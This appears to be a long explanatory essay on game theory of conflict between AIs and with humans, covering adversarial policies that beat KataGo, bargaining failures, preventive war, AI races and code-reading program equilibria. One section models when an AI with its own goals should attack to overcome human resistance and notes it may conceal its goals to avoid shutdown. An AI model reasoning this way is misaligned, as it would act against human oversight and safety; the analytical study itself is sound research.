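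The winner needs exponentially many states because an opponent with n states can repeat any of about 2^n / n different patterns of n moves forever, and the winner needs a separate loop of at least n states to match each one. Exponentially many states are also enough, because the winner only has to predict what the opponent does while the opponent keeps losing, not identify it completely. There are about 10^24 possible machines with 10 states, but at most 20,480 ways for them to behave while losing every round.

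### From states to bits

The gap looks even larger when we measure memory in bits. A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has 2^300 possible states. By Makarov's result, a single machine that is sure to beat every machine of this kind needs about 2^(2^300) states, and so about 2^300 bits of memory. That is about 2 × 10^90 bits, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

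A real device with 300 bits of memory isn't necessarily safe from a superintelligence. The number of states measures how much a machine remembers while it plays, but leaves out its instructions for what to do in each state. A machine that follows a random sequence of 2^300 moves would need instructions far too long for anyone to store. A real device would have a short program, so it would belong to a much smaller set of machines.

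Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long. With the 300 bits of memory, there are at most 2^1,300 possibilities. An opponent that always predicted what most of the remaining possibilities would do could be wrong at most 1,300 times, since each mistake would rule out at least half of them. Checking every possibility one by one is far beyond any computer, so the device's safety depends on there being no shortcut. A superintelligence might find one if the program was simple or badly designed.

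A supply of fresh random bits avoids this problem. Tossing a coin every round takes no memory, and an opponent that remembers every earlier toss still cannot predict the next one better than chance.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both can see the whole board, so a weaker player can't protect itself by hiding information. It can still win if it finds a weakness in its opponent.

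Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves, but this one played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

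The adversary was trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo and examined only 600 positions per move, but it won 97% of 1,000 games. In those games KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

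The Hex and Connect Four experiments in the previous section compared programs that had all learned to play well in general. Wang and colleagues instead searched for a program that could beat one particular opponent, so the earlier results don't necessarily mean that a player with much less training would nearly always lose in this setting.

### Can the stronger player fix its weakness?

KataGo's developers responded by adding practice games that started from positions with these rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 version that examined 32 positions per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same version when it examined 4,096 positions per move, with a slightly different form of the same trick.

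In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first was the practice that KataGo's developers had added to its training. In the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was causing its vulnerability.

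| Defence | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these attacks were new versions of the ring trick. The 91% result came from a different attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Training that adversary took 6% as much compute as training the program it beat.

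The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, they used 18 times as much compute to train the adversaries as to train the defender. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

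The attackers had several advantages that a weaker AI might lack in a real conflict. They could practise for as long as they liked against an unchanging copy of their opponent. A superintelligence would probably guard its software closely and keep learning during the conflict. It could also reason about a strange strategy in ways that a Go program can't. People who have just learned the rules of Go can understand how to avoid the ring trick, so a superintelligence with KataGo's experience might well have noticed the danger itself.

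In a real conflict, though, the stronger AI might not have time to learn from a defeat. KataGo's developers could improve it because losing a game did no lasting damage. If a weaker AI used one such trick at the right moment, it might permanently disable the stronger one.

### Does skill make upsets rarer?

KataGo beats amateur Go players, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. If cycles like this were common among superintelligences, a weaker one might often find a strategy that beat a stronger one.

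Czarnecki and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rare near the highest levels of skill. If you stack a game's strategies by skill, with the best at the top, and draw each level wider the more cycles it contains, the result looks like a spinning top. Terrible strategies form few cycles because they lose to almost everything. Strategies of middling skill form many because they have different strengths and weaknesses. Near the top, strategies have few weaknesses left to exploit, so the stronger one usually wins.

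Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo doesn't fit this picture well, because it is far better than any human yet belongs to a cycle that includes amateurs. One possible explanation is that KataGo is still a long way from perfect play, which is far beyond any computer. Another is that cycles are rare among the strategies players develop while trying to play well, but can still be found by someone who looks for them.

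Perfect play is probably much further away in a real conflict between AIs than in Go, because the AIs would have far more possible moves. Two superintelligences might both be better than humans at everything and still be in the wide part of the spinning top, where strategies can beat each other in cycles. But the existence of cycles doesn't show that the weaker AI would win often, since it would still have to find the right strategy before it lost.

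### Safe moves that are too hard to find

In a game of perfect information, such as Go or chess, a player never needs to randomise. Each position has a best move that guarantees the player at least the value of the game from there, so the minimax guarantee exists in Go just as it does in matching pennies. A weaker player could protect itself completely if it knew the best moves, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and nobody can work out the best move in all of them.

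Some games of perfect information are easy to solve. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. If there are two equal piles, the second player can win by copying each of the first player's moves in the other pile. A child who knows this can beat a superintelligence that has to move first. How well a weak player can defend itself depends more on how hard the safe strategy is to find than on whether the game has hidden information.

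Hidden information doesn't always make that strategy easy to find either. Tossing a fair coin is right in matching pennies because the two moves are equally good. A fugitive who used each bridge equally often would have a guaranteed survival chance of 56.7% instead of 59.5%. That is a small loss, but the fugitive has only three options and knows the risk of each. An AI defending thousands of computers might have no idea how to divide its effort or how much it would lose by dividing it badly.

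### When the guarantee is worth little

The minimax theorem shows that a guaranteed result exists, but that result might be terrible. Suppose an AI hides its only backup at random in one of 10 places. A rival that can search one place has a 10% chance of finding it, but a rival that can search nine has a 90% chance. Neither rival could improve its odds by being more intelligent, but the second rival's greater resources make the hiding AI's guaranteed result much worse.

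The guarantee can also be zero, as it is for the follower in the swamping case of the earlier example. When the follower can arm by giving up 5, it can guarantee itself 13, because it expects 18 from a fight. The theorem is compatible with both swamping and a close contest, and we can tell which one we face only by estimating the value.

Breaking even on average may also not be enough to survive. A player that tosses a coin in matching pennies can expect to lose about half its rounds. If a single loss meant destruction, it would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving 10 rounds. A weaker AI might therefore do better to avoid repeated contests than to play each one perfectly.

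### Moves that only one side knows about

So far, both players have known which moves are possible. But suppose the stronger player in matching pennies can see the coin before choosing its move, and the weaker player has never imagined this is possible. The weaker player tosses its coin as usual, expects to average zero, and loses every round. Tossing the coin is the right strategy for the game it thinks it is playing, but in that game nobody can see the coin in advance.

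Research on games with unawareness studies players who may not know every move available. Each player has its own list of possible moves and its own beliefs about what is on the other players' lists, and does the best it can with those. Under ordinary uncertainty, a player that is unsure whether its rival has a certain weapon can estimate the probability and prepare for it, but a player that has never thought of the weapon can't do either. Any result its strategy guarantees therefore holds only against the moves it knows about.

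If the stronger side knows a move that the weaker side doesn't, and no defence can stop it, the stronger side simply wins. The contest is strategic if a simple precaution would stop the move, such as tossing the coin inside a closed box, because the weaker side's choices then matter. But the weaker side has no particular reason to take that precaution unless someone warns it. A warning could therefore change who wins, even if both sides' resources stayed the same.

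A weaker AI might also suspect that its list of possible attacks is incomplete. It couldn't describe a missing attack, but it could estimate the chance that one exists. In the example where arming uses up 5 units and the leader can see whether the follower has armed, the follower ends up with 35 units if it arms and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the leader might have an unknown attack that defeats even an armed follower, which would then lose 5 units. Arming would still be worthwhile unless the chance of such an attack was above 87.5%. The follower might also choose precautions that work against many kinds of attack, such as keeping more backups.

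The stronger side may be unaware of some moves too. It probably knows more moves than its rival, but the rival may have tried some that it never considered. KataGo's training made it extremely good at Go but didn't teach it to recognize when a ring of its own stones was in danger. A leading AI that calculated a 99% chance of winning would still have to estimate how much risk its calculation had left out.

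## If both sides can foresee the winner, why would they fight?

A fight between two AIs would use up chips, power stations and time that both want. If they know roughly who would win, they could divide the prize to match the odds and avoid the damage. Yet states sometimes fight wars whose outcome looks obvious beforehand. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can happen even when both sides are rational, and his model also applies to AIs.

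### A split that beats a fight

In a simple example, two sides are competing for a prize worth 100. The stronger side would win a fight with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger side therefore expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a fight, and the weaker side expects 30 − 10 = 20. Both would do better than fighting with any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is 20 wide because the two sides avoid a combined loss of 20 by not fighting.

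Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys part of the prize. If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of a prize worth 100, each side expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 from fighting, so both would accept any split between 40/60 and 60/40. The 60/40 split between the leader and the armed follower in the first section was a bargain of this kind. Fighting was worth 42 to that leader and 18 to the follower, so both would have accepted any split that gave the leader between 42 and 82.

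Now suppose that the stronger side would win 99% of the time and each side again loses 10 by fighting. The stronger side expects 89 from a fight. The weaker side expects 1 − 10 = −9, so it would rather give up everything than fight. The bargaining range for the stronger side's share runs from 89 to 100, so the two sides can still settle even though one gets almost everything. The weaker side might keep as much as 11, but only if the stronger side believes it would resist. That threat is credible when the stronger side's chance of winning is 70%, because fighting is then worth 20 to the weaker side. At 99%, the weaker side would lose by carrying out the threat, so it needs some way to bind itself to resist.

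A leader that is certain to win all 100 but would lose 10 by fighting should still accept 90. In the swamping case, the leader loses nothing by fighting, so it has no reason to accept less than 100. This is why Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He points out that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

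### Agreeing on the winner but not on the odds

Two sides can agree on who would probably win and still find no deal, because they may disagree on how likely that is. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.95, it wants at least 85. If the follower puts the leader's chance at only 0.7, it wants at least 20 for itself. Those demands add up to 105, which is more than there is to divide. With losses of 10 each, no deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2.

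Goldstein expects this sort of disagreement between AIs and humans because scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, there has been no earlier war to learn from, and many people may assume that AIs will always be obedient tools. Two superintelligences would also have no earlier war to learn from, but they might have trained on similar data and reason in similar ways, which would make their estimates more alike.

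In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's explanation to AIs. Clifton calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that everyone involved would have preferred. One cause of such conflicts is private information, which is anything a side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival does not.

For example, suppose the leader doesn't know whether its follower is weak or strong. The leader would beat a weak follower 80% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time. A weak follower would accept 10 instead of fighting, but a strong one would want 40. If the leader offers 40, it keeps 60 and avoids a fight. If it offers 10, a weak follower accepts and the leader keeps 90, but a strong follower fights, and the fight is worth only 40 to the leader. The low offer is better on average if the leader thinks the chance of a weak follower is above 40%.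 If that chance is 70%, the low offer is worth 75 on average, so a rational leader makes it and accepts a 30% chance of war.

To solve this, a strong follower has to prove its strength, because a weak one would also claim to be strong. If proof is easy to give and the strong gain by giving it, any follower that stays silent will look weak, and in the end everyone may reveal their strength. But an AI that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength also helps its rival prepare for that weapon. Clifton suggests that AIs might instead reveal only what the bargain requires, and only after the other side has committed to a deal.

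### Lotteries and incompatible demands

Some prizes are hard to split. Suppose two AIs both want a chip factory that is useless if divided, and the stronger one would again win a fight 70% of the time. They could instead draw lots, giving the stronger side a 70% chance of getting the factory. The draw would be worth 70 to the stronger side and 30 to the weaker, more than the 60 and 20 they would expect from fighting.

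Whichever side loses the lottery gets nothing, but fighting would still be worth 20 to the weaker side or 60 to the stronger. Either loser would rather fight than accept the result, so a lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves to honour it. An easier solution may be for one AI to take the factory and give the other something else it values.

Clifton's account also covers deals that fail because each side commits to a demand before learning of the other's commitment. In the earlier example, where the bargaining range is 60 to 80, the two sides might expect to settle on 70/30. The weaker side could instead commit to accepting no less than 40. It gets 40 if the stronger side gives way and 20 from a fight if it doesn't, so it gains on average by committing if the stronger side is more than 50% likely to give way. By the same calculation, the stronger side could gain by committing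 to accept no less than 80. If each thinks the other will probably give way, both commit, their demands add up to 120, and they fight.

Similar failures can make a war worse after it has begun. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Limited war is therefore the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

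States coordinate on such limits by using obvious boundaries, like a coastline or the ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that AIs and humans would have few boundaries in common, since AIs may have no cities or civilians. Two AIs would be more alike, since both would depend on data centres and power stations. Sparing these might be an obvious limit to both, if either could win without attacking them.

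### Goals that make fighting attractive

In the cases so far, both sides see fighting as a waste, but an AI with certain goals would not. A purely spiteful AI wants its rival to do as badly as possible. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything less than its preferred deal. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are quite unlikely, but weaker versions of these goals can make other causes of conflict more dangerous by shrinking the bargaining range.

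Suppose the stronger side in the 0.7 example counts every unit its rival has as a loss of one unit to itself. A fight leaves it with 60 and its rival with 20, which it values at 40. It needs at least 70 from a deal, because a 70/30 split is also worth 40 to it. This shrinks the bargaining range from 60–80 to 70–80. If both sides are equally spiteful, only the 70/30 split is left, and neither side does better with it than with a fight.

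A taste for risk can have the same effect. Suppose a fight would destroy 20 of a prize of 100, and each AI values resources by their square, so that having the whole prize is four times as good as having half. With a 0.7 chance of winning the remaining 80, the leader would accept no less than about 67 for certain, and the follower no less than about 44. No split of 100 satisfies both, although each would prefer a peaceful lottery for the whole prize, at the same odds, to a fight.

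AIs might acquire such goals in training. Clifton points out that if developers select AIs for how well they score relative to their opponents, an AI can gain by lowering an opponent's score even if its own score falls somewhat. Evolutionary theorists have suggested that similar pressure can produce spite in animals.

### Which causes would greater intelligence remove?

| Cause of conflict | Could greater intelligence remove it? |
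|---|---|
| Private information | Perhaps, if each side can prove its strength without exposing its weaknesses |
| Inability to commit | Perhaps, if AIs can bind themselves or their successors |
| Indivisible stakes | Perhaps, if they can bind themselves to a lottery |
| Incompatible demands | No, though agreed fallback procedures could help |
| Goals that make conflict attractive | No |

Intelligence helps with the first three causes mainly by giving AIs new ways to prove their claims and keep promises. Better judgement alone might not do much to solve the problem of private information, because a more intelligent rival is also better at bluffing.

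These abilities could come too late. Clifton suggests that AIs might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. An AI might also delay making itself more transparent if the work would let a rival get ahead. Even much later, an AI civilisation's willingness to fight might be so complicated that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that use a lot of resources.

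Partial progress could even make things worse. An AI that can make its threats more believable may make more of them, and some of those threats will fail. Rivals could also get stuck with incompatible demands more often, since an AI that has firmly committed to a demand cannot back down when it discovers that its rival has done the same.

### When one side is about to fall behind

A promise not to use power that one doesn't have yet may be the hardest to keep. Suppose two AIs have even odds of winning a fight today, each would lose 10 by fighting, and they will divide a prize of 100 at some later date. By then, one AI's chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2. If it fights now, it expects 50 − 10 = 40. If it waits, its rival could expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so the rival won't leave it more than 30. The declining AI does better by fighting now, so it attacks.

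Both would be better off with a peaceful 50/50 split at the later date. The rising side might sincerely promise that split today, but once it is stronger, it can demand at least 70. This is a commitment problem, since both sides want the deal and it fails only because the rising side would later gain by breaking it. Both sides can therefore know the present and future odds exactly and still fight.

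According to the political scientist Robert Powell, two sides generally can't find a peaceful deal if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows, from one round of bargaining to the next, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting now. Later gains are counted at their present value. In the example, the amount the rising side could secure grows by 30, from 40 to 70, while peace saves only 20. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.35, it could still get up to 45 by waiting, which is more than the 40 it expects from fighting.

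The rising side can prevent the attack by conceding part of the prize early. Suppose the prize is worth 100, with half available now and half after the shift. Whoever wins a fight now takes both halves, and each side expects 40 from fighting. If the rising side hands over 40 of the first 50, the declining side already has as much as it could expect from a fight. The rising side keeps 10 now and can expect between 30 and 50 later, for a total of 40 to 60, so it does at least as well as it would by fighting.

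Early concessions are harder to make if they change the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, where whichever side held the high ground would gain a military advantage. Chips might be similar for AIs, because an AI that hands them over slows its own growth and speeds up its rival's. A deal over whether an AI may improve itself has the same problem, since even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power to a limited degree.

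The speed of the shift also matters. If power shifts gradually, the rising side can make a series of small concessions, each enough to persuade its rival to wait a little longer. A sudden jump in capability leaves no time for these concessions, or for the declining side to find allies. Goldstein therefore considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous shifts. He expects AI development to produce them through recursive self-improvement and abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow.

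Which side has the motive to attack depends on how the gap between them is changing. In the earlier example of growth with diminishing returns, the leader's chance of winning under the ratio form with m = 1 fell from 80% to 55%. If each side loses 10 by fighting, the leader expects 70 from fighting at once and at most 65 from waiting, so it has a reason to attack even though it would still be ahead if it waited.

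When growth speeds up, the follower has a reason to attack early. In the runaway example, the same formula shows the follower's chance of winning falling from about 43% a year before the runaway date to about 5% a week before it. Fighting early is worth 33 to the follower, while waiting is worth at most 15. With steady exponential growth, the ratio between the two sides never changes, so neither has this reason to attack.

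### Attack now or keep growing?

An AI may also have to plan for rivals that don't exist yet. Companies regularly replace their models, and a new version with slightly different goals could shut an older one out completely. The older model has to choose between attacking now, while it is still weak, and waiting until it is stronger but has more competitors.

In a simple model of this choice, an AI must first overcome human resistance and then enter a contest that every AI is equally likely to win. Its overall chance of winning is its chance of overcoming humans divided by the number of AIs, including itself. At the start, it is the only AI and has a 1% chance of overcoming humans. The table compares an AI that improves faster than competitors appear with one that improves more slowly than they appear.

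| Years before attacking | Own chance doubles yearly, number of AIs grows by half | Own chance grows by half yearly, number of AIs doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

The AI that improves quickly should wait about 6.6 years, until it is certain to overcome humans, and then attack before more competitors appear. The one that improves slowly should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail. We might therefore see many hopeless attacks by weak AIs before a strong one acts.

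Competition also gives an AI a reason to act early. If the fast improver had another plan that it could carry out after two years, but with only a 50% chance of overcoming humans, its overall chance of success would be about 22%, more than three times its chance if it waited until it was certain to overcome them.

The model leaves out bargaining, which could change the result a lot. An AI with a 1% chance of getting everything should accept any reliable offer worth more than 1% of the prize, so a small share would be enough to persuade it not to attack. But the AI has to trust that whoever replaces it will keep honoring the deal after it has lost the power to attack. It may also have to reveal that it has goals of its own before anyone will make an offer, and its developers might respond by shutting it down.

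### Sabotage as a deterrent

States racing to build superintelligence face the same problem, since each fears that a rival will soon be too strong to resist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains these states, because a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

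A rival's sabotage might escalate from spying to secretly interfering with a model's training, and then to openly attacking data centres or power plants with hackers or missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be much easier to carry out than to prevent. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles, while underground ones could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

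If they are right, the threat could substitute for the rising state's promise to use its future power kindly, which it cannot make credibly. Its rivals would not have to trust that promise, because they could stop the state from getting that power. But they would need to see what it is building and act in time.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that it is not obvious when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the strike. Both sides would watch each other with a suspicion "verging on paranoia", and a misunderstanding could start a war. He also argues that Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas deterring a rival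 from building superintelligence depends on threatening to strike first.

Some of these objections have replies. Delaney notes that an unclear threshold can still deter, as when Russia doesn't know exactly what a drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. A state could also start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the threat and leave time to negotiate.

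Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the US will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

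The case for preventive war depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would let one state dominate. That would make the case much weaker. He would rather states promised not to attack each other's AI projects, spread out and protected their own, and kept the ability to retaliate.

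But gradual progress may make war less likely without protecting the follower from losing. If each small step harms the follower less than a war would, it may never have enough reason to fight, and it could end up just as weak as after a sudden jump. Delaney suggests that the US could exploit this by expanding its computing power so gradually that China never had a clear reason to intervene.

Losing to a much stronger state also doesn't have to mean losing everything. Delaney distinguishes a lead that makes victory almost certain from one that also lets the leader win with almost no losses. With the first kind, the US might still leave China alone to avoid losing trade or exposing its cities to any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons. In the bargaining model, the leader's chance of winning is close to 1, but its expected losses from fighting are not close to zero.

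### Does it pay to hold back?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more cooperative conclusion from similar assumptions. The usual case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this advantage would also give rivals a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Racing would also make states more likely to lose control of the AI, and would threaten democracy in the winning state by giving a few people enormous power. Both states would therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

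Trust still matters. In one example, the US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If a way of checking on China cut that 20% to 5%, the US would do better to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman assume a winner-take-all race to criticise the argument for racing on its own terms. They think that if superintelligence improved military power gradually, other states could probably keep up, or intervene long before one side's advantage became decisive. There would then be less reason to race or to launch a preventive attack.

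*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the size of the prize as a variable, W, which is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. Racing is faster, but if the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of losing control of the AI, in which case both states lose C. "Pausing" in this model means developing as safely as possible, so a state that pauses can still win.

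For two evenly matched states, with the model's lower level of uncertainty about the technology, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Whether that is worth the extra risk depends on W and C. The model's formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Only a race is stable | A race or a pause is stable | Only a pause is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
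| 1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.5 | C below 0.3 | C from 0.3 to 3.9 | C above 3.9 |

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), both states race when the winner takes all. If the loser instead keeps 30% of the value, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. When W is below about 0.39, a mutual pause is stable even if C is zero, because the risk of spoiling a victory is enough to deter racing.

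The formulas also show when the follower would take risks that the leader wouldn't. If W is 1 and the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses and the follower races for any C between about 1 and 3.7. Similarly, an AI that is far behind might build a successor it can't control, while the leading AI would be more careful.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

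A larger disaster makes restraint more attractive in that model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster may not deter anyone. Two players each decide whether to be the first to deploy an AGI. It is worth V if it works and costs I to deploy, and π is the chance that it works. If it fails, both players lose D. The first to deploy gets

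(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the other gets

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

where S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI works with probability 0.8, a disaster costs each player 200, and the player who goes second gets no share. A player prefers going first to going second whenever the AGI is worth more than 12.5, but can expect to profit only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the gap between these values the suicide region. If the AGI is worth 40, a player loses 18 on average by going first and 40 by going second, so each hurries to go first. Doubling the cost of a disaster to 400 raises the region's upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

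In this example, the region disappears once the follower gets about 44% of the prize. It always disappears if the two share equally, because going first then brings no extra reward to offset the cost of deployment. Tan suggests that states could agree in advance to share the gains, and could make whoever deploys an AGI without safety certification forfeit a large deposit.

The result also depends on the assumption that someone will deploy. If neither player in the example ever did, each would get zero, which is better than losing 18. A player that could trust its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Katzke and Futerman describe the same problem of trust. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable before a race begins, but assumes the rival will accelerate once the race has started.

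The race gets worse when each player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own has an 80% chance of working and its rival's only a 70% chance. Going first seems to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × 200 = 20. That is more than the cost of deployment, so each player would rather go first even if the AGI were worth nothing. An AI that trusted its own goals and feared its rival's could reason the same way.

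For two AIs, how much the loser keeps depends partly on what the winner wants. In the earlier button example, A values its own victory at 3 and B's victory at 2, so the winner's advantage for A is only a third. B gets nothing if A wins, so the winner's advantage for B is 1. In a race, A would have good reason to hold back but B would not, even if they had equal resources and agreed about every risk.

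## What changes if AIs can read each other's code, bind themselves or merge?

Some of the fights in the previous section happen because one side can't trust the other to keep a promise. Humans can't look inside each other's heads to check, but AIs are programs, so two of them might read each other's code. They might also rewrite their own goals so that they no longer wanted to break a promise, or they might merge into a single system. These abilities could prevent many fights, but the AIs would still have to agree on who gets what.

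### Programs that read each other

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each player might get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. A player that knows its rival is bound to cooperate still does better by defecting, so, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

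A conditional commitment can work. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea back to Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied it to a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses an action. The economists McAfee and Rubinstein had already discussed such programs, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

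Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and get 2 each. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, an equilibrium in which the players choose programs that can read each other's code.

Cooperating only with an exact copy is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make both defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two AIs from different companies would have no chance of matching exactly.

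A program could instead look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defect if it finds none. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this approach. Small differences in code no longer matter, because the program checks what its opponent will do. A program that always defects can't exploit it, since there is no valid proof that such a program cooperates.

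The outcome is less obvious when two of these proof-seeking programs meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show that they do cooperate. According to the theorem, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is that the program cooperates with its copy. If a proof of it exists, the program finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. This follows from the code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

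Real programs can't search forever, but the result still holds if they can search through long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes in design can matter a lot. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds friendlier than the original, but two copies of it both defect, because Löb's theorem lets them prove that they will. When this program meets the original, it cooperates and the original defects.

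Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore studies programs that simulate their opponents instead. In an earlier design by Oesterheld, the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. If the opponent works the same way, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after an average of 20 programs, when one cooperates outright. The programs that led to it then copy that choice, so they all cooperate. A program that always defects gets an average of only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 against this design, compared with the 2 it could get by cooperating.

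With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 1.9 more on average and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation they run. The opponent also mustn't be able to tell that it is in a simulation, or it could cooperate in every simulation and defect when the choice is real.

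### Many possible deals

Tennenholtz also proved that mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes program equilibria can produce. Under this result, known as a folk theorem, they can produce any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

If fighting is the worst that two AIs can do to each other, programs that read each other's code could enforce any split in the bargaining range, which ran from 60/40 to 80/20 when the stronger side had a 70% chance of winning. But reading code doesn't determine which split they choose. If one program accepts only 80/20 and the other only 60/40, they fight, even if each understands the other perfectly.

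In the swamping case, reading code can't help the follower, which could make perfectly reliable promises and still have nothing the leader needs.

Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence about the equilibrium that programs would reach. They listed the equilibria among eight simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some, both sides always cooperated, in others both defected, and in one each player scored an average of 1.5. They then simulated populations in which programs that scored better became more common, and every population ended up cooperating fully. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This is encouraging, but both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas two AIs dividing a prize would disagree about which peaceful deal was best.

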